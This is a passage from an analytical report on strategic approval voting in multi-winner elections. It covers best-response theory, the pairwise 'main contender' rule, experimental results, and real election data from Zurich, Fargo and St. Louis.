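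Lee doesn't require values to be additive. A voter might care only about the best member of the committee, or the best two, or more generally the best j. Such a voter has a best response with at most j names, because they can drop everyone else without losing anything. Nobody cares about more than k members, so a limit of k approvals never rules out all of a voter's best responses. A lower limit can rule them all out. For example, if everyone else abstains and ties go against the voter, a voter who cares about three members needs three approvals to get their favourites elected.

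This supports a limit of k as long as the other ballots stay the same. Lee then looks for equilibria, where no voter has a reason to change their ballot given how everyone else votes. A limit, or anything else that discourages ticking names, could push people towards the shortest ballot that achieves their aim. Lee calls voters who always choose that ballot "lazy".

Lazy voters may never stop changing their ballots. Suppose two voters choose between P and Q for one seat, and P wins ties. The first voter prefers P and the second prefers Q. If nobody votes, P wins, so the second voter approves Q. The first voter responds by approving P, who wins the tie. The second voter's approval is now useless, so they withdraw it. The first voter's approval is then unnecessary, so they withdraw it too, and the cycle starts again.

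More generally, Lee shows that in any equilibrium among lazy voters, each loser has no approvals and each winner has at most one. Such equilibria tend not to exist when voters want different people. If voters instead prefer sincere ballots whenever these do equally well, an equilibrium exists whenever there are more voters than candidates. Lee finds one in which every winner has at least two approvals and every loser has none, so no voter can improve the result alone. But a sincere best response may need more than k names, which a limit of k names per ballot would forbid.

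Equilibria with sincere ballots can have poor outcomes. In one of Lee's examples, three voters fill two seats from P, Q, R and S, relabelled here so that ties are broken alphabetically. One voter ranks them Q, P, R, S and cares only about the best winner. The other two rank them R, S, Q, P and care about both winners. In one sincere equilibrium, the first voter approves P and Q and the others abstain. P and Q win, although two of the three voters would rather have R and S. Neither of those two can change the result alone, because R or S could only tie with P and Q and would lose the tie. Lazy voters would elect Q and R instead, which the majority prefers to P and Q. A limit could therefore help as well as harm, but Lee's first result does not show that it is harmless.

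### How participants' ballots compare with the best responses

In Scenarios A and B, participants approved more candidates when there were more seats, as the payoffs favoured, but their ballots had about one name too many. With one seat, the best response had one name, and most ballots had two or three. With three seats, the best response had two names, and most ballots had three. In Scenario B, a participant who always ticked their three favourites gave up 3 to 6 cents per election.

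Best responses also became rarer as seats were added. They made up 24.7% of ballots in these two scenarios with one seat, 19.7% with two and 14.2% with three. (The figure for one seat should equal the 22.8% of ballots for exactly the voter's favourite, since that was the published best response in every case. Scheuerman and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

Their totals over all scenarios show the opposite trend, with best responses rising from 25.6% for one seat to 38.4% for two and 49.6% for three. The three-seat total doesn't fit the results for the individual scenarios, where the best response made up 14.2% of ballots in Scenarios A and B, 20.4% with the disliked candidate and 9.2% with the neutral leader. In most of the dominated elections no ballot could change the participant's earnings, but even if every ballot there counted as a best response, the total would be only about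 35%. The totals for one and two seats may also be too high, if Scheuerman and colleagues counted complete ballots as best responses to the neutral leader. The apparent increase is therefore poor evidence that people vote more strategically when there are more seats.

In the disliked-candidate scenario, where mistakes had worse consequences, people did better with two seats. Between 38% and 50% of them cast a best response, depending on how many ballots were missing. With three seats, only about a fifth of ballots had the right four names, and people tended to tick too few.

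The neutral leader is the hardest case for the first explanation. Approving only C and D was best for any number of seats, and adding A cost 0.4 cents with one seat, 0.8 with two and 1.25 with three. Yet the complete ballot, which adds A, became more common with each extra seat, including from two seats to three, where the groups were randomly assigned. Participants may have had a rough sense that more seats leave room for more names, which is often true, without working out whether it was true here.

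## What a strategic voter should do in a large election

In the paid experiment, a single vote often affected who won a seat, but with thousands of voters it almost never does. A voter has a rough idea of who is ahead, perhaps from polls, and their ballot matters only if the count turns out much closer than expected. *Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting* (Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2016) works out the best response for this voter, with any number of seats and candidates. When more seats are open, some voters have a reason to tick more names and others to tick fewer.

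### How counting errors create ties

Laslier and Van der Straeten assume that values are additive and that voters are never indifferent between two candidates. Each voter knows how the others intend to vote, but any given vote has a tiny probability ε of being recorded wrongly, so that an approval is lost or a candidate receives one that nobody gave. These errors are independent across voters and candidates. Every result therefore has some chance of happening, which gives the voter a reason to care about their ballot even when the expected result isn't close.

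Suppose 100 other people vote to fill two seats, and their ballots give A 60 approvals, B 50, C 44 and D 30. The last voter can change the result only if two candidates are tied for the second seat or one vote apart. B and C tie after six errors, each of which either takes an approval from B or gives one to C. A and C could also tie for the second seat, but only after 16 errors, and D needs 20 to catch B. A and B could tie after ten errors, but that tie doesn't matter because both would still have seats.

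A tie that requires g errors has a probability of roughly a constant times ε^g. If one vote in a thousand goes wrong, the chance that B and C tie is a little over one in a billion, and a tie between A and C for the last seat is more than a billion billion times less likely. These probabilities are tiny, but the best ballot depends only on their relative sizes, because without a tie the result is the same whichever ballot the voter casts.

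The most likely decisive tie is always between the weakest expected winner, in place k, and the strongest expected loser, in place k+1, because no other expected winner and expected loser are as close together.

### The pairwise rule

Number the candidates c1 to cm by the place in which the voter expects them to finish. If the voter decides anything, it is most likely the race between ck and ck+1, so they should approve whichever of the two they prefer and leave out the other. Any other expected winner is most likely to lose their seat to ck+1, the closest candidate outside the committee. Any other expected loser is most likely to take a seat from ck. When ε is small enough, the best response is therefore:

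- approve an expected winner if you prefer them to ck+1, the strongest expected loser;
- approve an expected loser if you prefer them to ck, the weakest expected winner.

Lachat, Laslier and Van der Straeten (2015), in *Strategic Voting under Committee Approval*, call the candidate used in each comparison the "main contender". The rule extends Laslier's work on one-seat elections in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (2004), later published as *The Leader Rule*. With one seat, the voter compares the leader with the runner-up and every other candidate with the leader.

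Take the voter from the first example in this report, who values A at 0.40, C at 0.20, D at 0.01 and B at nothing. If they expect the candidates to finish in the order A, B, C, D, the rule gives these ballots:

| Seats | Weakest expected winner | Strongest expected loser | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A, C, D |
| 3 | C | D | A, C |

The voter approves D, who is worth one cent, only when there are two seats, because D's main contender is then B, whom the voter likes even less. D's main contender is A when there is one seat and C when there are three, and the voter prefers both of them to D.

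Only the order of the values matters here, so the three ballots would stay the same if D were worth 19 cents instead of one. In the small elections of the paid experiment, the amounts mattered too.

Under ordinary approval voting, approving a safe candidate does no harm, because it takes nothing away from anyone else on the ballot. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) studies a proportional method in which the first candidate a voter approved who wins a seat adds one point to the committee's score, the second adds half a point and the third adds a third. Under this method, a voter can gain by leaving out someone who will win anyway, and in some elections can do so without risk after seeing about one in k of the ballots. Sinay and Gonen describe ordinary approval voting as strategyproof, meaning that no voter ever gains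 by misreporting, but they assume that voters only care how many of the candidates they find acceptable win seats. Voters who rank the candidates still have to think about who is likely to win, as the pairwise rule shows.

### How many names the rule puts on a ballot

The rule also determines the length of the ballot. The following derivation goes beyond Laslier and Van der Straeten's paper. Each of the m candidates faces one comparison, so the number of names is

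(expected winners the voter prefers to ck+1) + (expected losers the voter prefers to ck).

A voter who ranks the candidates in their expected order of finish prefers all k expected winners to ck+1, the strongest expected loser, and prefers no expected loser to ck, the weakest expected winner. This voter approves k candidates. A voter with the reverse ranking prefers no expected winner to ck+1 and every expected loser to ck, so they approve the m − k expected losers.

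Each comparison is between two different candidates, and the voter prefers the first in exactly half of all possible rankings. With m comparisons, the average ballot across all rankings therefore has m/2 names, whatever the number of seats.

More generally, suppose a voter sides with the expected result in a share p of the comparisons, meaning that they prefer the expected winner to the expected loser. On average they approve

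kp + (m − k)(1 − p)

names. If p stays the same, each extra seat changes this by 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is more than a half. With five candidates, the lengths are:

| Voter | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates in the expected order | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ranks them in the reverse order | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Average over all 120 rankings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sides with the expected result 75% of the time | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

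With one seat, the reverse voter approves c2, c3, c4 and c5, because the voter prefers all four to the expected winner. With three seats, c4 and c5 are the only expected losers, so the voter approves just those two.

In large elections, the first explanation predicts longer ballots only for voters whose tastes mostly agree with the expected result. Even for them, an extra seat usually adds less than one name. For an extra seat to add 0.4 names on average, the difference between the two groups of students, p would have to be 0.7. Ballot length may also rise and then fall as seats are added. The voter above approves one name for one seat, three for two seats and two for three.

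### When the best response skips a candidate

Laslier and Van der Straeten prove that the rule always gives a sincere ballot if there is one seat (k = 1) or one fewer seat than candidates (k = m − 1). For any other number of seats, some voters should cast an insincere ballot.

In the earlier example with two seats, A, B, C and D are expected to finish in that order. Suppose a voter likes B best, then D, then A, and C least. The voter approves the expected winners, A and B, because they prefer both to C. They don't approve D because they prefer B, D's main contender. This ballot is insincere because the voter approves A but not D, whom they like better.

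The gap makes sense because A and D matter in different races. If A is at risk of missing a seat, A would most likely lose it to C, the voter's least favourite, so the voter should approve A. If D has a chance of a seat, D would most likely take it from B, the voter's favourite, so the voter should not approve D. No sincere ballot is right for both races. Approving only B, or only B and D, doesn't help A against C. Approving B, D and A helps A but also gives D a vote that could make B lose the seat.

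With one seat, this conflict can't arise, because the voter compares all the other candidates with the leader. The voter approves everyone they prefer to the leader, and the leader too if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. Either way, the ballot has no gap. With m − 1 seats, there is only one expected loser, and the voter compares every expected winner with that candidate, so the same argument works with the expected loser in place of the leader.

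Insincere best responses are fairly rare if all rankings are equally common. With four candidates and two seats, only 2 of the 24 rankings produce one, namely the ranking above and its reverse. With five candidates and either two or three seats, 16 of the 120 rankings do.

This seems to contradict the proof in *How long is a piece of string* that a voter always has a sincere best response. Lee attributes the conflict to a different meaning of "best response", since the rule builds a ballot from pairwise comparisons. But Laslier and Van der Straeten derive those comparisons from expected value. A simpler explanation is that Lee's voter knows the other ballots for certain. When the candidates' totals are all at least three votes apart, that voter can't change the result, so every ballot is a best response, including the sincere ones. If there is even a tiny chance of error, the voter is no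 longer indifferent, and the best ballot may be insincere.

### Two seats and three candidates

In 1984, Gary Cox solved this problem for elections with two seats and three candidates, where each voter could vote for one or two candidates. According to Laslier and Van der Straeten, he found that a strategic voter votes either for their favourite alone or for their two favourites, depending on their preferences and on how they expect others to vote.

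Under the pairwise rule, the voter always approves either c2 or c3, whichever they prefer, and adds a second vote for c1 if they prefer c1 to c3. The voter therefore approves two candidates under three of the six possible rankings and one under the other three, for an average of 1.5. The average for one seat and three candidates is also 1.5. The voter never approves their least favourite in either case, so Cox's limit of two votes never restricts the voter, and the two-seat result also applies to approval voting.

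Gregor (2013), in *The Optimal Ballot Structure for Double-Member Districts*, notes that two-member districts like Cox's were the norm in English elections from the thirteenth century until 1885, and that nine state legislative chambers in the United States still used them when he wrote. Gregor analyses a larger contest for two seats, in which two parties each put up one good candidate and one poor one. Voters care more about party than quality, and nobody knows how many voters support each party.

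In this model, approval voting leads to the same outcome as a limit of two votes. Voters approve both of their own party's candidates, and the larger party takes both seats regardless of quality. The reason is that the decisive race is for the last seat. If a voter's party turns out to be larger, its weaker candidate competes with the other party's stronger one for the second seat. If it turns out to be smaller, its stronger candidate competes with the other party's weaker one. A voter who wants to be ready for both cases needs to approve both candidates. (In the state elections of 2010 to 2012, which allowed two votes, one party won both seats in 78.5% of these districts.)

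### What happens when everyone follows the rule

So far we have taken the expected result as given. If everybody votes by the pairwise rule, the election is in equilibrium when their ballots produce the result they expected. Laslier and Van der Straeten show that in any such equilibrium, a candidate wins a seat if and only if at least half the voters approve them. A Condorcet winner (a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote) wins a seat if there is one.

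This suggests that voters should, on the whole, approve more candidates as seats are added. In equilibrium, most voters side with the expected result in every comparison the rule uses, so p is above a half for the electorate as a whole. The rise may be small, because that majority can be a bare one, which would put p only just above a half.

An equilibrium may not exist if majority preferences form a cycle. With one seat, there is an equilibrium only if there is a Condorcet winner. With two or more seats, there may be several equilibria, even when majority preferences form a clear order. In one example with two seats, a majority prefers W to each of the others, X to Y and Z, and Y to Z. Suppose voters expect W and Y to win, with W as the weaker winner and Z as the closest loser. They decide whether to approve Y by comparing it with Z, and most approve it. They decide whether to approve X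 by comparing it with W, and most don't approve it. Because no voter compares X with Y directly, Y wins a seat and X doesn't, even though most voters prefer X to Y.

The problem is milder if the candidates can be placed on a line from left to right and each voter prefers candidates closer to their own ideal point. At least one equilibrium then always elects the top k candidates in the majority order. Other equilibria may exist, but at most k different committees can win in equilibrium. Each consists of consecutive candidates on the line and includes the Condorcet winner.

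More seats make approval voting less representative. If each party runs k candidates for k seats and voters care mainly about party, the majority's party can win every seat.

### Limits on the number of approvals

Some elections that use approval ballots limit each voter to V names, so a voter may have to choose which races matter most. In the procedure Lachat and colleagues describe, the voter orders the candidates by the vote gap between each candidate and that candidate's main contender, smallest first. The voter then goes down the list, approving each candidate they prefer to the main contender, until they run out of approvals.

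The limit creates a coordination problem that unlimited approval voting avoids. In an example from Laslier and Van der Straeten, 85 voters fill two seats, with at most two approvals each:

| Voters | Ranking, best first | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | P, Q, R, S | P, Q |
| 10 | Q, R, P, S | Q, R |
| 20 | R, S, Q, P | R, S |
| 10 | R, Q, P, S | R |

Q gets 55 approvals, P 45, R 40 and S 20, so Q and P win. Each ballot is a best response to the others. Now a fifth candidate, T, joins the race, and all 85 voters like T best. If everyone expects T to do badly, T's race with P looks like the least likely to matter, so voters consider T last. By then, 75 of them have used both approvals. Only the ten who approved R alone have one left, so T gets ten approvals and loses. Nobody has a reason to change their ballot, even though all would be happier with T on the committee.

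Without the limit, all 85 voters would approve T as well, and T would win easily. They would approve T even if they expected T to lose, because T's main contender is P and they all prefer T to P.

Lee found that a voter who knows the other ballots can always cast a best response by approving at most k candidates. In a large election, however, the voter prepares for several possible ties at once, which may require approving more than k. For example, with five candidates and two seats, the voter with the reverse ranking wants to approve three.

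A limit of k also makes ballots longer as seats are added, even if tastes don't agree with the expected result. With five candidates and all rankings equally common, the average strategic ballot has 2.5 names without a limit. Cutting off each ballot at k names brings the average down to 1 for one seat, 1.83 for two and 2.33 for three. Longer ballots in real elections with more seats may therefore come from the limit itself. The experiments had no limit, so this can't explain their results. (Zurich does have one, and about 70% of voters' decisions on individual candidates in its 2011 government election fit the rule.)

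The strictest limit on how many candidates a voter can support is a single vote, even though several seats are open. Cox (1994), in *Strategic Voting Equilibria under the Single Nontransferable Vote*, found that with k seats, exactly k + 1 candidates get votes in the most natural equilibria, because strategic voters abandon the rest.

### Three-way ties and small gaps

Laslier and Van der Straeten assume that voters ignore ties between three or more candidates, which they present as a realistic account of how people think in a large election. They acknowledge in footnotes that a three-way tie can take as few errors as a two-way tie. A three-way tie can also change a voter's best response.

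In the earlier election with expected scores of 60, 50, 44 and 30, suppose a voter likes C best and prefers A to B. Under the rule, the voter should not approve A, because A's main contender is C. But A's seat can be at risk if A drops to about B's 50 votes while C rises to the same level. All three then compete for two seats, and approving A hurts B's chances as well as C's. If the voter approves C but not B, 62% of the combinations of errors that most easily put A's seat at risk lead to a three-way tie. Taking these ties into account, the voter should approve A if A's value is more than about 74% of the way from B's to C's.

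The problem remains in a larger electorate. If the number of voters and all the scores are multiplied by a hundred, three-way ties still make up about 40% of those combinations.

The model also assumes that any two candidates are at least three votes apart. Otherwise the voter's own ballot could change who is in places k and k+1, and a voter following the rule would compare candidates with the wrong person. This is a mild assumption in a large election, because a voter would need very precise information to expect a smaller gap.

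Both assumptions fail in the paid experiment, where most candidates had three or four votes and several were tied. In Scenario B with one seat, the participant should approve D, B and A under the rule, since all three are worth more than C, the leader. But approving D alone pays better, because approving B and A too would leave them tied with both C and D. It is also unclear whether to approve C, because four candidates share second place and any of them could count as the strongest expected loser. With two or three seats, the weakest expected winner is unclear too.

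Participants don't seem to have followed the rule. In Scenario A with one seat, the leader is worth nothing, so a voter following the rule would approve all four valuable candidates, including the one worth a cent. In Scenario B, the voter would leave that candidate out unless E counts as the runner-up. Scheuerman and colleagues found no such difference between the scenarios, and few of the one-seat ballots were complete.

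The dominated scenarios come closer to the model. With two or three seats, three votes separate the last expected winner from the first expected loser, although ties remain within each group. The leaders are all worth nothing to the voter, so the rule recommends the complete ballot, which was also the most common choice. This is weak support for the rule, since people who simply approve everyone they like would cast the same ballot.

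### Errors that affect whole parties

Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the mathematics, but most polling errors are not independent. If a poll underestimates support for one party, it probably underestimates support for all of that party's candidates.

Suppose that A and B belong to one party and C and D to the other, and that the real result differs from the expected one by the same number of votes for each candidate. If A and B each lose three votes and C and D each gain three, B and C tie for the second seat, as before. But by the time the swing is large enough to put A's seat at risk, C has overtaken A, and the tie for the second seat is between A and D. This happens at a swing of 15 votes, when C has 59, A and D have 45 and B has 35.

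A's main contender is therefore D instead of C. The voter who ranks the candidates B, D, A, C should now approve B and D, which is a sincere ballot. The best ballot still depends only on the contest for the last seat, but expected scores alone are not enough to identify a candidate's main contender.

### Committees whose members depend on each other

The rule also assumes that a candidate's value to the voter doesn't depend on who else wins. Suppose A and C are engineers, and the earlier voter wants only one engineer on the board. If A and B are expected to win, C is a good substitute for A but a poor one for B, because replacing B with C would put two engineers on the board.

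A version of the rule still works if the voter compares committees instead of individual candidates. They should approve an expected winner if they prefer the expected committee to the same committee with ck+1, the strongest expected loser, in that person's place. They should approve an expected loser if they would prefer the committee with that person in place of ck, the weakest expected winner. The same argument applies because, in the most likely tie involving any candidate, the other seats go to the people expected to win them.

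But the expected committee changes with the number of seats, so the value of each candidate can change too. A voter might approve a second engineer for a board of seven but not for a board of three, for reasons unrelated to which ties are likely. Such preferences can also affect who stands and on what platform. *Elections in Double-Member Districts with Nonseparable Voter Preferences* (Lacy and Niou, 1998) shows that these preferences create several equilibria in elections for two seats, including some in which candidates take extreme positions. The fixed payments in the paid experiment rule out this complication, at least for participants who cared only about the money.

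## The view that voters take the number of seats as a guide

Voters in an approval election can tick as many names as they like. According to the second explanation, they use the number of seats as a guide, so when they read "elect three", they tick three names.

There are good reasons why voters might approve as many candidates as there are seats. Many are used to doing so, because in an ordinary election for a three-seat commission each voter gets three votes. It is also the most literal way to follow the ballot's instructions. If a committee's value to a voter is the sum of its members' values, the voter's three favourites make up their ideal committee of three, and a ballot for exactly those names would elect it if nobody else voted.

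The habit of approving k candidates for k seats also works often enough that a voter might never notice a problem with it. When a fixed order settles ties, a voter who knows the tally never needs to approve more than k candidates. In a large election, a voter whose preferences match the expected result should approve exactly k.

### Ranking the candidates and stopping at k

Under the "Take the X best" rule, a voter approves their X favourite candidates and ignores the tally. The rule needs some way to set X. Scheuerman and colleagues mention that the voter might leave out every candidate worth less than some amount, or stop at a big drop in value from one candidate to the next. "Take the k best" instead sets X to k, the number of seats.

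Some psychologists see rules like this as second-best shortcuts for people who can't work out the right answer. Others, including Scheuerman and colleagues, argue that people can do better by ignoring some of the information when the situation is uncertain. A tally taken before everyone has voted may be a poor guide to the final count, and a voter who tailors a ballot to it can end up worse off.

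Still, a voter who ignores the tally has no obvious reason to stop at k. Suppose a voter in a large election has no idea who is ahead, so every pair of candidates is equally likely to tie for the last seat. Approving candidate c is then equally likely to help c against any other candidate d, with a gain proportional to u(c) − u(d). The approval is worthwhile if these differences add up to more than zero, which happens exactly when c is worth more than the average candidate. This condition doesn't depend on the number of seats. The voter who values A at 0.40, C at 0.20, D at 0.01 and B at 0 should approve A and C whether there are one, two or three seats.

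Ignoring the tally may be sensible, but it doesn't explain why voters tick more names when there are more seats. That happens only if voters also treat the number of seats as a hint about how many names to tick.

### How well the rule pays

Scheuerman and colleagues tested "take the X best" by simulating their four student elections, each with two seats and again with three. They broke ties by lottery and left up to three people still to vote. They calculated the expected value of every possible ballot and compared four of them with the best one: the favourite alone, the two favourites, the complete ballot, and a ballot that would be best if nobody else were left to vote.

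Taking the X best, with X equal to one or two, gave the highest expected value in five of the eight cases. The ballot tailored to the current tally did so in three, and the complete ballot in one. (These add up to nine because, in one case, the tailored ballot was also a ballot for the favourite alone.)

The rule did well in the elections with a worthless leader or a one-cent leader. When other people had yet to vote, voting for the two favourites was best for either number of seats. With the worthless leader, the tailored ballot became the worst of the four when two or more people had yet to vote. With two seats and nobody left to vote, adding the leader to a ballot for the favourite makes no difference, because the leader gets a seat anyway. If more votes are coming, the leader's seat is no longer certain, and the extra vote can help a worthless candidate keep it.

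The rule also did well with three seats when two candidates worth nothing to the voter were far ahead. Those two were likely to take two of the seats, so the voter's own candidates were mostly competing with each other for the third, and ticking only the favourite was best. With two seats, the voter's candidates had so little chance that electing any of them would have been a gain, so the complete ballot was best. The rule failed outright when a disliked candidate might win, because the voter then needed to tick everyone else, including a candidate worth nothing.

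These results make the rule look better than it is, because the right X changed from case to case and a voter who ignores the tally cannot know which X is right. If X always equals k, the rule was best in only two of the eight cases, the two-seat elections with a worthless leader and with a one-cent leader. With three seats, it approved too many candidates in three elections and too few in the fourth. The mistakes often cost little, though. In the election with the worthless leader and nobody left to vote, taking the k best cost less than 2 cents with two seats and 5 cents with three.

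Scheuerman and colleagues also calculated what a student would have earned, had the money been real, by following one rule through all four elections with ties broken alphabetically. Their figures were $1.11 for the best responses, 86 cents for the two favourites, 59 cents for the complete ballot and 29 cents for the favourite alone. But their payoffs for the election with the disliked leader don't fit alphabetical tie-breaking. The table below gives the earnings recalculated with alphabetical tie-breaking throughout, as the average of the totals for two seats and three.

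| Rule | First three elections | All four, with the disliked leader |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 73.5¢ | 88.5¢ |
| Favourite only | 68.5¢ | −19¢ |
| Two favourites | 51¢ | 11¢ |
| k favourites | 28.5¢ | 41¢ |
| Complete ballot | 28.5¢ | 43.5¢ |

In the first three elections, ticking only the favourite did nearly as well as voting perfectly, and taking the k best did much worse. In the fourth, the short ballots allowed the candidate who cost a dollar to win a seat, while taking the k best kept that candidate out with either number of seats. The published ranking, which puts the two favourites well ahead of the complete ballot, therefore depends on the faulty payoffs.

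### How many people could be following the number of seats

Suppose a share f of voters always tick k names, and everyone else ticks L names on average, however many seats there are. The average ballot then has

fk + (1 − f)L

names, so each extra seat adds f. The same formula covers a milder version of the explanation, in which every voter starts from the number they would otherwise have ticked and moves a fraction f of the way towards k. In both versions, an extra seat adds at most one name.

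The students with three seats ticked about 0.4 more names than those with two. If following the number of seats explained all of this difference, about 40% of students would have to do it. But in the election with the one-cent leader, only 9 of the 66 students with two seats ticked exactly their two favourites. Another eight ticked A and B, so some may have matched the number of seats without choosing their favourites. In the election with the disliked leader, only 10 ticked exactly their two favourites. Strictly ticking as many favourites as there are seats can therefore account for less than half of the difference.

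The results of the paid experiment allow for a larger share of followers, meaning voters who tick as many names as there are seats. In Scenarios A and B, 30.7% of two-seat ballots were for exactly the two favourites, so followers cast at most about 31% of the ballots. With three seats, 58.3% were for exactly the three favourites. Some of those voters might have ticked the same three names with any number of seats, because the fourth candidate was worth only a cent. But at most 40% of two-seat ballots had three names, so if the 58.3% consisted only of followers and people who always tick three, followers would have cast at least 18%. A mixture of about a quarter followers and a third who always tick three would fit both groups.

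The milder version fits these two scenarios less well. Ballots with four names were most common when there was one seat, but they should have been rarest then if having one seat draws everyone towards one name. However, the differences are small, and the one-seat elections always came first.

### Seven seats in Zurich

Zurich's regional government election of April 2011 is the best-studied real case. Nine registered candidates stood for the seven seats, and voters could approve up to seven candidates, the usual limit. An online survey asked voters whom they had approved and how much they liked each candidate on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 1,192 people who completed its first round, 502 had voted and rated all nine candidates.

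Laslier and Van der Straeten used these answers to test their pairwise rule, in which voters compare each candidate with that candidate's likeliest rival for a seat. They assumed that voters had correctly foreseen the result, which made the two critical candidates Martin Graf, a Green who won the seventh seat, and Hans Hollenstein, a Christian Democrat who missed it by 2,328 votes. When a respondent gave a candidate and the rival the same rating, the researchers chose between them at random.

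The rule correctly predicted 69% of the decisions on individual candidates, but all nine decisions for only 6.5% of respondents. It predicted an average of 4.23 approvals, close to the actual 4.39, but too few full ballots, as the distributions from Lachat and colleagues show. The last column comes from a sincere model that Van der Straeten, Lachat and Laslier (2018) tested on the same data in a chapter of *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting*.

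| Registered candidates approved | Respondents | Strategic model | Sincere model, cut-off at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 5.3% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 13.0% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 13.5% | 18.7% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 17.4% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| 6 | 10.6% | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| 7 | 22.9% | 12.3% | 21.2% |
| Average | 4.39 | 4.23 | 4.63 |
| Decisions predicted correctly | | 69% | 80% |

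Laslier and Van der Straeten conclude that some voters "approve seven candidates simply because there are seven positions to fill", and they put this group at about 10% of the electorate. The strategic model predicts that 12.3% of voters would approve seven candidates, but 22.9% did. The gap is more than five standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. If everyone outside the group approved seven as often as the model predicts, the group would make up 12% of the electorate.

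The sincere model accounts for most of the full ballots without any such group. Its voters approve everyone they rate above 5, up to the limit of seven, and ignore the tally. Anyone who likes seven, eight or nine candidates casts seven approvals, so the limit alone creates a peak at seven.

The result depends on the cut-off. The model predicts 15.3% full ballots with a cut-off of 5.5 and about 32% with 4.5. The chapter gives 15.3% for 4.5 as well, but that column then adds up to only 83%. A figure of 32.3% brings the total to 100% and reproduces the published average of 5.11. Van der Straeten and colleagues also tried using each voter's own average rating as the cut-off, which got 81% of the individual decisions right but predicted only 6.3% full ballots. That would allow for about 18% of voters to be filling seats. The estimated share of voters filling seats could therefore be anywhere from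 zero to 18%, depending on how the other voters decide whom to approve.

The evidence for this view also depends on what result voters expected. A poll two weeks before the election put Markus Kägi of the right-wing Swiss People's Party in eighth place, just short of a seat, though he finished fifth. Respondents liked Kägi less than Hollenstein, so they preferred more of the other candidates to the main rival if that rival was Kägi. If voters relied on the poll, the strategic model predicts 4.9 approvals on average and many more ballots with six or seven names, and it still predicts 68% of decisions correctly. Some voters who seemed to be filling the seats may therefore have been voting strategically, based on the poll.

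The sincere models' higher accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. About half of the people in the first round had already voted by post when they rated the candidates, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match their votes. The researchers also chose the fixed cut-offs without a theory of where voters should set them. The ballot recommended under the strategic model is also sincere for 90% of respondents, so the two kinds of model often give the same result.

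The Zurich data rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, in which every voter names a full committee of seven. About 77% of survey respondents approved fewer than seven registered candidates, and the average in the official count was only 3.96. (The survey average was higher, probably because people who could rate all nine candidates knew more about them.) Voters could also write in any eligible citizen, and 8% of all votes went to write-ins, so some ballots with five or six registered names may have been full. But including write-ins raises the official average only to 4.31.

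Even the voters who used all seven votes may not have been following the number of seats. Seven was also the most votes they could cast, and they may not have wanted to waste any.

### One seat, one name

When there is one seat, voters who tick as many names as there are seats will tick only their favourite, as most voters are used to doing in other elections. In *Sophisticated Approval Voting, Ignorance Priors, and Plurality Heuristics* (2007), Regenwetter, Ho and Tsetlin looked for this habit in data from seven real approval elections. They asked whether voters who ticked one name did so sincerely, by choosing their favourite, or strategically, by choosing the better of the two front-runners. They found that a substantial number of voters ticked one name and did so sincerely. An internet experiment supported their main findings.

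Short ballots in one-seat approval elections may mean that people vote as if they had only one vote. But they could also come from people who would tick one name for any number of seats, perhaps because they care about only one candidate. Some people do vote this way even when there are two seats. In the student experiment, a ballot for the favourite alone was the most common choice in three of the four two-seat elections. Such voters make ballots shorter whatever the number of seats, so evidence from one-seat elections can't show how much of the tendency to tick one name comes from there being only one seat.

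### Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo, North Dakota, elected its mayor and city commissioners by approval voting, filling two commission seats at a time. Voters adopted the method in 2018 and used it in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The state legislature passed a ban in 2023, which the governor vetoed, and another in 2025, which the next governor signed. The city went back to its old method in June 2026, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026).

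The state reports each candidate's share of all votes, so approvals per ballot have to be calculated. MPR News (2022) reports that the leading candidate in the 2020 commission race had 24% of the votes but the support of 55% of voters. Dividing 55 by 24 gives about 2.3 approvals per voter. Totals on the independent site approval.vote agree with this.

All three Fargo races with such totals had seven named candidates. Voters ticked an average of 1.59 names in the 2022 race for mayor, which had one seat (approval.vote, *Fargo, ND Mayor*, 2022). In the commission races, which had two seats each, they ticked an average of 2.28 names in 2020 (approval.vote, *Fargo, ND City Commissioner*, 2020) and 2.21 in 2024 (approval.vote, *Fargo, ND City Commissioner*, 2024).

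Voters thus ticked 0.6 to 0.7 more names when there was a second seat, which would fit an f of 60% to 70%. But the candidates were different, and the race for mayor was lopsided. Tim Mahoney won it with approval from 65% of voters, twice as many as the runner-up. A strategic voter who likes the clear leader best has no reason to tick anyone else, so the first explanation also predicts many ballots with few names ticked in that race.

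The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, gives lower figures for some races. Its *Fargo's first approval voting election* gives a 2020 average of 1.8 and puts the two winners' support at 44% and 42% of voters, instead of 55% and 53%. All three figures are about a fifth lower than approval.vote's, as one would expect if the group also counted ballots left blank for the commission race. The group puts the average at 1.6 in 2018, when Fargo also filled two seats but voters could support at most two people. Removing the limit seems to have made only a modest difference, although again the candidates had changed.

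The Center for Election Science's *Fargo's second approval voting election runs smoothly* reports that voters chose an average of 1.37 names for mayor and 2.90 for the commission in 2022. This comparison is more useful because the same people voted in both races on the same day. The difference is about 1.5 names, or 1.3 if approval.vote's higher average for mayor is right. An extra seat can add at most one name, even if every voter follows the number of seats, so something else must have raised the commission average, such as the number of candidates or how many of them voters liked.

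In St. Louis, Missouri, voters approve one or more candidates in a March primary, and the top two advance to the April general election, according to Ballotpedia's *City elections in St. Louis, Missouri (2021)*. The primary therefore has two places to fill, although only one candidate can win the office. The city used approval voting for mayor again in March 2025.

| St. Louis primary | Candidates | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Ballots with only one name |
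|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor, 2021 | 4 | 44,571 | 1.56 | at least 44% |
| Mayor, 2025 | 4 | 34,945 | 1.40 | at least 60% |
| 21st Ward, 2021 | 6 | 1,409 | 1.38 | at least 62% |
| 1st Ward, 2021 | 3 | 1,156 | 1.11 | at least 89% |
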